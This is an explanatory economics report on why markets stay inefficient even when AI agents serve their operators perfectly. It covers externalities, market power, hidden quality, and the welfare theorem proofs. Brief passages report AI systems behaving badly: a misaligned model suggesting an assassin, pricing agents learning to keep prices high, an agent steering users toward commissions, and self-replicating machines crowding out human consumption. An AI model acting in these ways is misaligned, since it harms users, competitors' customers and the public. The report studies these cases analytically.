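# Market failures that remain when AI agents serve their operators perfectly

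## What is operator-aligned AI, and what is a market failure?

An AI agent is software that takes a general instruction, works out the steps and carries them out with little supervision. In a market it might search for a flight, haggle over a used car, set a shop's prices or trade shares. AI alignment researchers study how to make such systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue, and much of their work deals with agents that misread their instructions or pursue something else. But a market can waste resources even when everyone in it knows what they want and has competent, loyal help in getting it. Economists call this a market failure, and more obedient agents will not necessarily fix it.

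CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a unit of a free online textbook, gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Banana growers in Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone against weevils because it was legal and cut their costs. Rivers carried it to the coast, where it contaminated prawn farms and lobster fisheries, and people who ate the fish fell ill. None of these costs appeared in the growers' accounts, so a perfectly loyal farm manager would still have bought the pesticide.

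### Whose goals an agent serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that much writing on alignment doesn't specify whose goals it means. They say a system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, whether or not it imposes costs on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They define the operator as whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and note that different parties can hold these roles. For example, a company may supply a shopping agent that a household uses, and if the agent serves the company, it may steer the household towards whatever pays the best commission. In this report, a faithful agent is one that pursues its operator's goals without error and gives other people only as much weight as the operator does.

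Their example of the difference is a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network. The model meets its target. Political polarization rises sharply, Mark finds out, and he changes nothing. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment: the operator has what he wanted and the cost falls on everybody else. They also tell the story with a different ending, in which Mark is dismayed by the polarization. Now the model is a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it a narrower goal than the one he really had. The software and the harm are the same in both versions. (The link from engagement to polarization is a stipulation of the story, not a finding about real platforms.)

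In the conference slides *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, Korinek (2026) again classifies the recommender as directly but not socially aligned. He classifies a biased hiring algorithm the same way, although the 2022 paper treated a biased résumé screener as a failure of direct alignment. The classifications differ because the operators' goals differ. The developer in the earlier example wanted to avoid racial bias, while the algorithm in the slides only has to screen efficiently. So nobody can tell from an agent's output alone whether it is faithful to its operator.

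### What "perfectly" assumes away

Korinek and Balwit describe three steps between an operator's wishes and an agent's conduct, and each can go wrong. The operator first has to work out what the goal is, which Mark failed to do. He then has to convey it to the system. Another of their characters tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m., and the call wakes his boss instead of reaching his brother. Finally, the system has to turn the goal into the right actions. The résumé screener failed at this step because it learned from names and addresses the bias that its developer had tried to remove by deleting race from the data.

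The agent may also have acquired goals of its own. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an AI system to writing a contract. Neither a contract nor a reward signal covers every contingency, so a developer who has built a good optimizer may still not know what it optimizes. They cite an experiment in which a language model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

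Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, gives the gap a symbol. If $U_d$ is what the agent $d$ maximizes and $W_{\pi(d)}$ is the welfare of the person it acts for, the divergence between them is

$$D(d) = U_d - W_{\pi(d)}.$$

A perfectly faithful agent has a divergence of zero over every choice it might face. Perrier measures divergence from the person's welfare, while Korinek and Balwit measure it from the person's goals. These standards conflict when someone wants what is bad for them. An agent that faithfully buys a gambler more bets, for example, serves the gambler's goals but not their welfare.

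Real agents fall short on all these counts. Assuming that they do not isolates the problems that would remain. Perfect agents would not always be better for consumers, since Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which agents that misjudge their users' tastes push prices down so far that consumers gain on balance.

Serving an operator perfectly does not make an agent ruthless. Most people care somewhat about others, and a faithful agent acts on that concern to the same degree. Korinek and Balwit point out that if an operator were perfectly altruistic, direct alignment would also produce social alignment, though they warn that an altruist who misjudges what society wants becomes a dictator. Law and custom also limit what operators do through their agents. A civilian may not program a robot to kill, and an agent will not break the law if its operator would not. Faithful agents should therefore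 be compared with the same people acting for themselves, with the same scruples and under the same rules.

The difference lies in what the agents can do and at what cost. Korinek and Balwit use surveillance as an example. When surveillance took a great deal of labour, governments reserved it for a few important suspects, and a law against mass surveillance would have been redundant. AI made surveillance take far less labour, so the old rules became inadequate even if governments' goals stayed the same.

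### A small market in numbers

The surplus from a trade is what the item is worth to the buyer minus the least the seller would accept for it, whatever price they agree on. In an exercise from CORE Econ's *Supply and demand*, six supporters of the Blue team each want a ticket to a football match, which they value at 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Six Red supporters each hold a ticket and would accept no less than 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

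At a price of 5, four Blues are willing to buy and four Reds are willing to sell. If everyone takes that price as given, this is a competitive equilibrium, because the market clears and nobody wants to trade differently. The buyers gain 3, 2, 1 and 0, the sellers gain the same, and the total surplus is 12.

Now suppose the supporters bargain in pairs, and the keenest Blue happens to meet the most reluctant Red. The Blue who values a ticket at 8 buys from the Red who wants at least 7, the next Blue buys from the Red who wants at least 6, and so on. All six tickets change hands and both sides gain from every trade, but each trade yields a surplus of only 1, so the total is 6 out of a possible 12. The other 6 is deadweight loss, the surplus lost when an outcome is inefficient.

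The six bargains are wasteful because they leave a Blue who values the match at 3 with a seat and a Red who values it at 7 without one. If the Red bought the Blue's ticket for 5, both would gain and nobody would lose. An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so the equilibrium at 5 is efficient but the outcome of the six bargains is not.

### The first welfare theorem and its conditions

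The ticket market illustrates a general result, the first welfare theorem. *Market Failure* (1991) states that if there are enough markets, all consumers and producers behave competitively, and an equilibrium exists, then the equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The proof uses the fact that anything a person would have preferred to their purchases must have cost more than they could spend. It also assumes that people always want a little more of something. The same work defines market failure as the case in which the theorem's conclusion is false.

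Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, calls the theorem's assumptions extraordinarily weak, while CORE Econ calls its conditions stringent. Both are right, because Hammond takes complete, competitive markets in equilibrium as given and finds that hardly anything else is necessary, while CORE Econ also counts what such markets require: many buyers and sellers of identical goods, price-taking, no effects on outsiders, and contracts that cover everything the parties care about and cost almost nothing to enforce. Few real markets meet all four conditions. Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, lists the exceptions as externalities, public goods, economies of scale and imperfect information. Economies of scale belong with market power, because price-taking does not last where one large firm can undercut many small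 ones.

| Condition | Failure if it does not hold | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| A trade affects nobody outside it, or the effect carries a price | Externality | A recommender meets its engagement target and polarizes the electorate |
| One person's use leaves less for others, and sellers can exclude those who do not pay | Public good | A firm's planning agent cuts research that rivals could copy for nothing |
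| Every buyer and seller takes prices as given | Market power | Two shops' pricing agents learn that neither gains by undercutting the other |
| Both sides know what they are trading | Asymmetric information | AI-written certificates make fake goods look like authentic ones |
| There is a market for everything people would pay to have, avoid or insure against | Missing market | A worker's agent finds no insurer that will cover a career AI may end |
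| People choose what is good for them | Consumer mistakes | A seller's agent makes its offer at the hour when the buyer tends to overspend |

The evidence behind these examples is uneven. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite field evidence from German petrol stations. The fake certificates come from a hypothetical example by Perrier, in which authentic and fraudulent goods end up selling at the same price. The other rows only illustrate a mechanism.

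The rows also overlap. A firm whose research helps its rivals gives them an external benefit, so CORE Econ describes the same case as both a public good and a positive externality. One could also call most externalities missing markets, because the thing affected, such as a calm electorate, isn't traded.

Consumer mistakes differ somewhat from the other failures. The theorem's proof holds whatever people's preferences are, but the result is worth having only if those preferences are a fair guide to what is good for them. Hammond calls this assumption consumer sovereignty and treats it as an ethical judgement. He notes that governments that ban narcotics and make children attend school do not accept it in every case.

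A market failure requires both a breach of a condition and a loss of efficiency. The conditions are sufficient for efficiency, so a breach removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the market wastes anything. Perrier reads the failures of his own version of the theorem this way. A single seller of all the tickets who knew what each Blue would pay and charged exactly that would not be a price-taker, but he would still make every worthwhile sale.

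### Inherit, amplify or reduce

Faithful AI agents inherit a market failure if the deadweight loss is the same as when people acted for themselves, amplify it if the loss is larger, and reduce it if the loss is smaller.

In the ticket example, suppose that human traders make only the two most valuable trades, worth 6 and 4, because the third pair never find each other. The fourth pair has nothing to gain from trading, so the surplus is 10 out of a possible 12. Faithful agents that find every partner reduce the failure by adding the third trade, worth 2, which cuts the deadweight loss from 2 to zero.

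If each Blue who takes a Red's seat causes trouble that costs the people living beside the ground 3, the first trade has a net value of 3, the second 1 and the third −1. The human traders stopped at two trades, which happens to be the efficient outcome, with a net surplus of 4. The agents complete the third trade as before, which satisfies both their operators but reduces the net surplus to 3. The deadweight loss rises from 0 to 1, so the agents have amplified the failure. If the third pair had met without help, the loss would have been 1 with or without agents, and the agents would have inherited it.

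Both losses must be measured against the same best outcome, which here is one where finding a partner costs nothing. A larger loss does not mean people are worse off than before, because agents that make production much cheaper could make everyone richer while widening the gap between what the market delivers and what it could deliver.

### Efficiency and fairness

An efficient outcome can be grossly unfair. A seller who charged each Blue the most he would pay would take the entire surplus, and the result would be as efficient as the even split at a price of 5. In Hammond's harsher example, an economy may be Pareto efficient even though a dictator consumes everything except the minimum that keeps his slaves alive. Adding up money has another weakness, because a poor supporter who would pay 3 may want to see the match more than a rich one who would pay 8.

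Social alignment is therefore a wider standard than the absence of market failure. Korinek and Balwit note that a society that simply added up everyone's consumption would be pursuing only efficiency, while one that put its worst-off member first would often choose differently. They also count the fall in wages when AI displaces workers as one of AI's externalities. In a market that met all the theorem's conditions, the workers' loss would equal the gain to those who pay them, with no deadweight loss. The workers' complaint, possibly a very strong one, would be about distribution rather than efficiency.

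## When would a market of faithful AI agents be efficient?

Under the first welfare theorem, a competitive equilibrium is efficient because any outcome that made someone better off and nobody worse off would cost more, at equilibrium prices, than everything the economy has. This argument holds whether a person or a program does the buying, so the theorem covers a market of faithful AI agents as well as a market of people. Each market failure makes a particular step of the proof false, so going through the proof also shows how each one causes inefficiency.

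### The theorem and its proof

Take an economy with many households and firms. Household $i$ starts with some possessions $e_i$, including its own labour, and ends up with a bundle of goods $x_i$. Firm $j$ follows a production plan $y_j$, which lists outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones. If $p$ is the list of prices, then $p \cdot x_i$ is the cost of the household's bundle and $p \cdot y_j$ is the firm's profit. Households own the firms, so their incomes $w_i$ add up to the value of all possessions plus all profits:

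$$\sum_i w_i = \sum_i p \cdot e_i + \sum_j p \cdot y_j.$$

The lecture notes *Econ 201C* define a price-taking equilibrium as an outcome that the economy has enough resources for, in which each household likes its bundle at least as well as any other it can afford, and each firm earns the highest profit its technology allows at the going prices. The theorem states that every such equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that close to any bundle there is always another that the household likes better.

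The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a planner finds another possible outcome, with bundles $x_i'$ and plans $y_j'$, that makes household $k$ better off and nobody worse off.

**The household step.** Household $k$ prefers $x_k'$ to the bundle it bought. If it could have afforded $x_k'$, it would have bought it, so $p \cdot x_k' > w_k$. Every other household likes its new bundle at least as well as its old one, so $p \cdot x_i' \ge w_i$. If the new bundle cost less than the household's income, the household could have bought something slightly different that it liked even better. Adding up over all households gives

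$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i' > \sum_i p \cdot e_i + \sum_j p \cdot y_j.$$

**The profit step.** Each firm already earns the highest profit it can at these prices, so $p \cdot y_j' \le p \cdot y_j$.

**The adding-up step.** Households can consume only what they started with and what firms produce. As long as no price is negative, this means

$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i' \le \sum_i p \cdot e_i + \sum_j p \cdot y_j' \le \sum_i p \cdot e_i + \sum_j p \cdot y_j.$$

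This contradicts the household step, so the planner's better outcome cannot exist.

The football tickets give a numerical example. At the equilibrium price of 5, suppose the planner takes a ticket from the Red who wants at least 7 for it and gives it to the Blue who would pay at most 3. The Red needs at least 7 in money to replace a ticket with a market value of 5, so his bundle must be worth at least 2 more than before. The Blue gets a ticket worth 5 and gives up at most 3, so his bundle is also worth at least 2 more. The planner therefore needs at least 4 in extra value, but moving one ticket and some cash adds none.

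### Replacing the people with agents

Suppose an AI agent shops for each household and another runs each firm. The household step requires the purchased bundle to be the one the household considers best among those it can afford. A faithful agent buys that bundle, so the step holds. The profit step holds if the firm's agent maximizes profit at the going prices. Owners who cannot move prices want it to do so, because a higher profit lets them buy more. The adding-up step concerns physical quantities and does not depend on who makes the decisions.

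Agents use electricity and computer time. Perrier charges whatever an agent uses to the person it acts for, so the agent has no separate entry in the accounts. The household then buys its agent's services like any other good.

Faithful agents don't necessarily take prices as given, however. If a firm is large enough to raise the price by selling less, its owners want it to do so, and a faithful agent will. The theorem also assumes, unrealistically, that a household cares only about its own bundle. If a woman cares how well her neighbour eats, her neighbour's shopping affects her directly rather than through prices. This is a kind of externality, and it remains even when her agent acts faithfully on her concern.

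Agents may bring markets closer to the theorem's conditions in other ways. Hadfield and Koh expect that AI shoppers will remove much of the friction in trade by researching products and comparing prices. This would move markets towards the idealized economy that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu analysed in the 1950s, where every good has a market and trading costs nothing.

### Where each failure breaks the proof

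The household step assumes that a household's welfare depends only on its own bundle, so it fails when there is an externality. Suppose again that each Blue who takes a Red's seat costs the ground's neighbours 3. In the third trade, a Blue who values the ticket at 6 buys it for 5 from a Red who would have accepted 4, so each gains 1. The neighbours could pay each of them 1.2 to cancel the trade. The Blue and the Red would each be 0.2 better off, and the neighbours would pay 2.4 to avoid a harm of 3. The neighbours would prefer their new bundle even though it costs 2.4 less than their income. That 2.4 covers the payments to the Blue and the Red, so no money is needed from outside and the contradiction disappears.

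Externalities between firms invalidate the profit step instead. When banana growers poison a fishery's water, the fishery chooses the most profitable plan it can, given the poisoned water. If the growers stopped, it might be able to catch more fish and earn a higher profit than under its equilibrium plan.

The adding-up step fails for public goods. Suppose a firework display costs 10 and four households each value it at 4. None will buy it alone, but if each paid 2.5, each would gain 1.5. At the market price of 10, each household's bundle with fireworks costs 7.5 more than its income, so the household step is correct. The adding-up step gives a total excess of 30, but it counts four displays when one serves all four households.

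The profit step fails when a firm sets its own price. Suppose one company can provide seats at a cost of 3 each to the six Blues, who value them at 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. Its most profitable single price is 6, at which it sells three seats and earns 9. If it took that price as given, it would want to sell a fourth seat and earn 12. But to sell four it would have to lower the price to 5 for everyone, and its profit would fall to 8. So the company, or an agent faithfully setting prices for it, leaves the fourth seat empty, although the next Blue values it at 5 and selling it to that Blue for 4 would benefit both.

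Hidden quality breaks the household step because the price depends on a good's description, not its actual quality. If reliable and unreliable used cars sell under the same description at the same price, a buyer with an unreliable car would prefer a reliable one that costs no more, but she couldn't tell them apart when she chose. Missing markets break the same step. A worker might want to pay for insurance against the end of his career, but if nobody sells it, it has no price, so we can't conclude that he couldn't afford it.

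Mistaken choices invalidate the household step only if the planner judges people's welfare by something other than their choices. The gambler prefers no other affordable bundle to the one with the bets, but a bundle without them may be both better for him and cheaper.

### When agents make mistakes

Real agents are not perfectly faithful, and Hadfield and Koh distinguish two problems that agents' mistakes can cause. First, an agent may buy its user a worse bundle than the user could have had at the same prices, just as people sometimes do for themselves. Second, if many agents make mistakes, prices may stop reflecting what people want. The second problem does not arise if markets are large enough that no household has much effect on prices, and if the mistakes are independent and average zero.

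Suppose a million households each want 10 litres of milk, and each agent buys either 9 or 11 with equal probability. Total demand should be 10 million litres, and the typical error in the total is only about 1,000 litres, or 0.01 per cent, so the price is almost exactly right. But if every household uses the same model and the model always buys 11 litres, demand rises by 10 per cent and producers respond by supplying more milk than households want. Hadfield and Koh mention that errors could become correlated if agents are biased towards certain marketplaces or if third parties manipulate their choices. Widespread use of one supplier's model would be another cause.

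When errors cancel out, the price is right but the outcome is still inefficient. In the milk example, half the households have a litre too much and half have a litre too little. A household with 11 litres could sell one to a household with 9 at the market price, and both would be better off. The theorem's household step has failed for all of them.

Small errors can do more harm when people are looking for partners than when they are buying at a price. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang (2025) in which AI "clones" search for matches on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population with almost no effort, but each represents its person slightly inaccurately. When people differ in enough respects, they do better by meeting just two candidates in person than by relying on the clones.

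### Machines that make more of themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes a more drastic failure. Its economy has machines, electricity and a consumption good. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts one period, and decides how much of the limited electricity to give it. The machine's software determines what it makes. The machine first produces $h$ new machines with copies of the same software, then uses its remaining capacity to produce consumption goods. The efficient software has $h = 1$, so the machine replaces itself and uses the rest of its capacity to make goods for people.

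Suppose an efficient machine produces 1.5 units of output, made up of one new machine and half a unit of consumption. A copying error creates a machine with $h = 1.1$, which makes 1.1 new machines and 0.4 units of consumption. If firms can't tell the two types apart, they give both the same electricity. After 50 generations, each original mutant has about 117 descendants, while each efficient machine still has one.

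If buyers can read the software perfectly, the market can stop this. The price of mutant machines, those with $h$ above 1, can fall to zero. A firm then earns nothing by making more of them, so it gives them less electricity, and they cannot outgrow the efficient machines. But perfect information alone isn't enough, because the efficient outcome is also an equilibrium when all machines sell for the same price as the consumption good. At those prices, firms have no reason to give the mutants less electricity, so the mutants spread.

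If buyers can't read the software at all, there are two equilibria. One is efficient, and in the other, machines produce only machines and people consume nothing. Only the second is stable, meaning that a few mutants cannot take it over.

The surprising case lies in between. Suppose buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines each firm produced. The signal is the true number plus an error between $-a$ and $a$. Since an efficient machine produces one, any signal above $1 + a$ reveals a mutant. Even if the market then destroyed all the mutant's offspring, its growth rate would be at least

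$$h \, G(1 + a - h),$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the error, so that $G(1+a-h)$ is the chance that the mutant escapes detection. At $h = 1$ the expression equals 1. Ely and Szentes assume that the error's probability density is continuous, which means that it falls smoothly to zero at the edges. A mutant only slightly greedier than normal therefore gains copies faster than it gains risk, and the efficient equilibrium is unstable however small $a$ is.

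Suppose the error lies within 0.1 of zero and has a triangular distribution, with small errors the most likely. A mutant that makes 1.05 machines escapes detection 87.5 per cent of the time, so the expression is 0.92 and strict enough policing would wipe it out. A mutant that makes 1.01 machines escapes 99.5 per cent of the time, so its numbers grow by about half a per cent per generation even under that policing.

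Ely and Szentes's argument that the efficient equilibrium is unstable depends on the assumption about the edges. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the mutant that makes 1.01 machines would escape only 95 per cent of the time, the expression would be 0.96, and the argument would fail. Their claim that "even the slightest departure from perfect transparency" ends in catastrophe thus holds for smooth noise, but their proof doesn't extend it to all noise.

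Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post on an earlier draft, contains two other objections. The model has constant returns to scale, but rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. People in the model also have very few ways to contract with or control the machines. Adding rising costs and more means of contracting and control both seem likely to help people, but without a worked-out model it is hard to know whether these changes would preserve the efficient equilibrium or only slow its collapse.

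This problem is closer to hidden quality than to disobedient AI, because the market cannot distinguish mutants from efficient machines. When machines and consumption goods have the same price, a firm earns exactly as much from a mutant as from an efficient machine, so the mutant's owner loses nothing. In the equilibrium without consumption, electricity is free, and a firm with an efficient machine could make a profit by producing for people, but it has no way to order such a machine.

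### Perrier's restatement

Perrier restates the theorem for an economy in which AI systems make choices for people. He first classifies each AI system as a tool, a delegate that chooses on someone's behalf, or an entity whose own welfare counts. Only those whose welfare counts enter the test of efficiency, so changing who counts can change which outcomes are efficient.

His theorem requires every delegate either to have a divergence $D(d)$ of zero or to face a charge that corrects for the divergence. It also requires that nobody manipulate another's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or being subject to some rule. Quality, liability and similar attributes must have prices, and everyone must be a price-taker. Under these conditions, the usual proof of efficiency works, with rights and delegation costs added to the list of goods.

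The restatement is useful mainly because it makes assumptions explicit. Ordinary statements of the theorem assume that the chooser is also the person whose welfare counts, and Perrier separates the two. He also covers chains of delegation. If a household's agent hires a travel agent that hires a booking agent, each link may add a divergence, and the theorem depends only on the sum of these divergences.

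He also shows how much an unfaithful agent can cost its user at given prices. Suppose the agent scores each bundle as $W + D$, the user's welfare plus an error. Let $z^{\#}$ be the best affordable bundle and $z^{\dagger}$ the one the agent buys. The agent gave its purchase at least as high a score, so

$$W(z^{\dagger}) + D(z^{\dagger}) \ge W(z^{\#}) + D(z^{\#}).$$

Rearranging gives

$$W(z^{\#}) - W(z^{\dagger}) \le D(z^{\dagger}) - D(z^{\#}) \le 2 \sup |D|.$$

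If an agent never misjudges the value of a basket of groceries by more than £3, its user never loses more than £6. The worst case occurs when the agent overrates the basket it buys by £3 and underrates the best one by £3. The £6 limit doesn't include losses that arise when many agents' errors move prices.

The theorem's definitions already contain much of its conclusion, though. Perrier defines the correcting charge as one that makes an unfaithful delegate choose what would have been best for its user. Such a charge always exists in theory, because subtracting $D$ from the delegate's score leaves the user's welfare, but it is hard to find someone who knows $D$ well enough to set the charge. His definition of equilibrium also includes the inequality that the profit and adding-up steps depend on, although he notes that this inequality follows from the standard assumptions about production.

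Perrier agrees that bad delegation, manipulation and unverifiable quality are familiar market failures, but argues that AI makes them more common and more important. The theorem provides no evidence that AI has this effect.

### What the theorem leaves out

How fairly an efficient market treats people depends on what each household owned at the start. According to the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing possessions and then letting people trade, if preferences and technologies are suitably convex. This condition rules out economies of scale, among other things. The government also needs to know a great deal about each household to redistribute without distorting anyone's choices. In a companion paper on the second theorem, Perrier argues that redistribution may also fail when people care about rights that no amount of goods could replace.

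The first theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists. Suppose a factory costs 10 to open and can then make any number of units for 1 each. At a price of 1 or less, it cannot recover the 10, so it stays closed. At any higher price, a price-taking owner would want to produce without limit. If customers want some units at a price of 1 but only a finite number at higher prices, no price clears the market, even when faithful agents do the trading.

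Even if an equilibrium exists, trading may not lead to it. In the 1970s Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that the total demand of perfectly rational people can respond to prices in almost any way. Even if prices rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus, they may therefore cycle forever without clearing every market. *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026), which models language-model agents as firms serving a single orchestrating firm, accordingly treats existence, efficiency and convergence as separate problems and requires an additional condition for convergence.

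The theorem has little to do with growth either. Textbooks often present it as a proof of Adam Smith's idea that an invisible hand guides selfish people towards the common good, which Blaug calls a historical travesty. Smith thought of competition as rivalry between businesses, and he admired commercial society because it grew quickly. The idea of firms too small to affect prices came from Augustin Cournot in 1838. Blaug dates the theorem to Vilfredo Pareto in 1906, after which economists largely forgot it until John Hicks and Nicholas Kaldor revived the subject in the 1930s. Arrow seems to have been the first to number the two welfare theorems, in 1963.

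Efficiency can conflict with growth. A patent lets an inventor charge more than the cost of making another copy, which prevents some mutually beneficial trades today, but governments accept this loss because patents encourage people to disclose and spread knowledge. If agents instantly competed away every profit, a market could be efficient at each moment and still leave little reason to invent anything.

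### Does a broken condition prove waste?

The theorem's conditions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary, as Alex Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics*. Economists sometimes treat them as necessary. Tabarrok quotes Dani Rodrik as saying that the theorem, because of its long list of conditions, proves that well-designed interventions can improve on markets.

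He adds that, in practice, the conditions sufficient for efficiency are much stronger than the necessary ones. In Vernon Smith's laboratory markets, a handful of imperfectly rational traders were enough to produce competitive results. Other markets have been very efficient with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that bid more or less at random.

Tabarrok's logic is correct, so anyone who claims that faithful AI agents leave a market inefficient has to find an actual alternative that would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The neighbours' payment to cancel the third ticket trade, the shared fireworks, and the fourth seat sold for 4 are all such alternatives.

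The experiments support a narrower conclusion than Tabarrok's wording might suggest. They show that markets can be efficient without numerous or clever traders when the buyer knows what is for sale and the trade harms no one else. This finding doesn't extend to trades that cause pollution or to cars whose defects buyers can't see. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that economies with hidden information or missing markets are normally somewhat inefficient.

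The results with zero-intelligence traders also suggest that faithful agents may matter least where markets already work well. If programs bidding at random can capture most of the surplus, a highly capable, faithful agent can add little to the total, although it may win its operator a larger share.

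## What happens when a deal harms people outside it?

Suppose a delivery company asks its AI agent for the cheapest route, and that route sends lorries down a residential street at five in the morning. The residents lose sleep, but they have no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the disturbance. If the company's owners don't mind, a faithful agent will choose that route even if it predicts the disturbance perfectly, because its goal doesn't include avoiding noise.

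Arthur Cecil Pigou gave the classic account of this problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what an activity yields to the person who chooses it with what it yields to everyone. One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. The railway adds trains until the last one just pays for itself, but once we count the burnt trees, the last few cost more than they are worth.

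Korinek and Balwit similarly define an AI system's externalities as its effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. They add that society should usually weigh these harms against the benefits rather than reduce them to zero. For example, a train can be worth running even after its operator pays for the trees it damages.

### The size of the loss

Suppose buyers would pay $A - bQ$ for the last of $Q$ units of a product, and making that unit costs producers $C + dQ$. Each unit also does harm $e$ to outsiders. Faithful agents for the buyers and producers keep trading until the last unit is worth just what it costs to make:

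$$A - bQ_m = C + dQ_m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q_m = \frac{A-C}{b+d}.$$

The efficient output also takes the harm into account:

$$Q^* = \frac{A-C-e}{b+d}.$$

The market therefore makes $e/(b+d)$ units too many. The last of these costs society $e$ more than it is worth, and the first costs almost nothing extra, so the average loss on each is $e/2$. Multiplying the two gives the deadweight loss:

$$\text{DWL} = \frac{e^2}{2(b+d)}.$$

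For example, suppose buyers will pay $100 - Q$ for the Qth unit, which costs $20 + Q$ to produce, and each unit does 20 of harm to outsiders. The market produces 40 units at a price of 60, but the efficient output is 30. At 40 units, buyers and producers gain 1,600 and outsiders lose 800, for a net gain of 800. At 30 units, the gain is 1,500 and the harm is 600, for a net gain of 900. The difference of 100 is the deadweight loss, which matches the formula. A tax of 20 per unit, the remedy Pigou proposed, would reduce output to 30, though Ronald Coase later argued that the parties might reach the same output by bargaining.

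An operator's concern for others reduces the loss quickly. If producers counted half the harm as a cost of their own, their agents would stop at 35 units and the loss would fall to 25. But concern can also reduce output too far. If every buyer and every producer counted the full harm of 20, output would fall to 20 units and the loss would again be 100.

### When cheaper production makes the loss larger

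Now suppose AI reduces the cost of making each unit by 20. Output rises from 40 to 50, and total harm rises from 800 to 1,000. The efficient output also rises, from 30 to 40, because cheaper units are worth making in larger numbers. The market still makes ten units too many, so the deadweight loss is still 100. The starting cost $C$ doesn't appear in the formula. (Since AI has changed the cost of production, each loss here is the gap from the best outcome possible at the costs of the time.)

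In this example, the market failure remains even though the agents serve their operators faithfully. Net surplus rises from 800 to 1,500, but outsiders receive none of the gain and are 200 worse off.

The result depends on straight supply and demand lines and constant harm, and AI could increase the loss in several ways. One is by making supply flatter. Costs often rise with output because producers run short of inputs such as skilled staff. Software is easy to copy, so an agent that replaces those staff may make the last unit as cheap to produce as the first. If every unit costs 20, the market makes 80 units instead of the efficient 60, and the loss is 200. Demand could also become flatter if shopping agents made buyers more willing to switch between products. Halving $b$ in the original example raises the loss from 100 to 133.

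Each additional unit may also do more harm than the one before, as when smoke that would disperse in small amounts makes a town's air dangerous in large ones. Suppose the last unit does harm of $0.5Q$ when output is $Q$. Before AI, the market makes 40 units and the efficient output is 32. The last unit does harm of 20, so the loss from the 8 extra units is half of 8 times 20, or 80. When AI cuts costs by 20, the market makes 50 units and the efficient output is 40. The last unit then does harm of 25, and the loss from the 10 extra units rises to 125.

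Finally, AI may make a harmful activity affordable for the first time. Suppose production originally costs $110 + Q$ and no buyer would pay more than 100, so nobody makes the product. AI lowers the cost to $90 + Q$, and the market makes five units, each doing harm of 20. Even the first unit costs society 110 and is worth only 100, so the efficient output is zero. The loss rises from zero to 75. Korinek and Balwit's surveillance example follows this pattern, since mass surveillance used to be rare because of the labour it took.

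AI can reduce the loss by making the activity less harmful. Halving the harm per unit cuts the loss to a quarter. But a faithful agent looks for less harmful methods only if they save its operator money, a rule requires them, or the operator cares about the harm.

### Harms that work through prices

When AI lowered the price from 60 to 50, a producer without AI received 10 less per unit. He never agreed to this, and nobody compensated him. But his customers paid 10 less, so his loss on the units he still sold was their gain. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it works through prices. In a real externality, such as smoke or noise, no buyer or seller gains what the victim loses.

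Pigou at first confused harms that make society poorer with price changes that only transfer money. In 1912 he argued that an industry whose costs rise as it grows will become too large, because each new firm raises costs for the others. Allyn Young replied the next year that if costs rise because firms bid up rents, landlords gain what the firms lose.

Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that the fall in wages when AI displaces workers is a pecuniary externality. Suppose a translator charges 50 for a job and could earn 45 doing something else in the same time. If an AI service offers to do the translation for 47, she can keep the work by lowering her fee to 46. The client then gains the 4 that she loses, so the lower fee wastes nothing.

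If the AI service can do the job for 40, she does better by leaving than by matching that price. The client saves 10 and she loses 5, a net gain of 5 for society, because her time is worth more elsewhere. The client's agent makes the efficient choice without considering her welfare, because the lowest fee she would accept already reflects her alternatives. By contrast, none of the prices the delivery company pays reflect the residents' lost sleep.

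So the translator's loss doesn't show that the market is inefficient, unless her fee can't adjust. Suppose an agreement fixes it at 50 and she can't find other work, so her free time is worth only 20 to her. If the client switches to AI at 40, the client saves 10 and she loses 30. The switch wastes 20, because the AI costs 40 and she would have done the work for as little as 20. Price changes can also cause inefficiency when people can't insure against them, a problem of missing markets.

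Data centres have effects of both kinds. If they push up the price of electricity, other customers pay more and power companies receive more. Pollution from the power stations is a real externality.

### Pollution from data centres

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated the cost of this pollution for about 2,800 data centres. He assumed that each one ran at 55 per cent of capacity to estimate its electricity use, then applied the average emissions of power stations in its region. He used an air pollution model to estimate the early deaths caused by some of these emissions, and valued each death at roughly $10 million and each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190.

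The data centres used 251 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, between 5 and 6 per cent of American generation, and caused $24.6 billion in damage, about four-fifths of it from greenhouse gases. The damage came to about $100 per megawatt-hour, while the average commercial price of electricity was $134.

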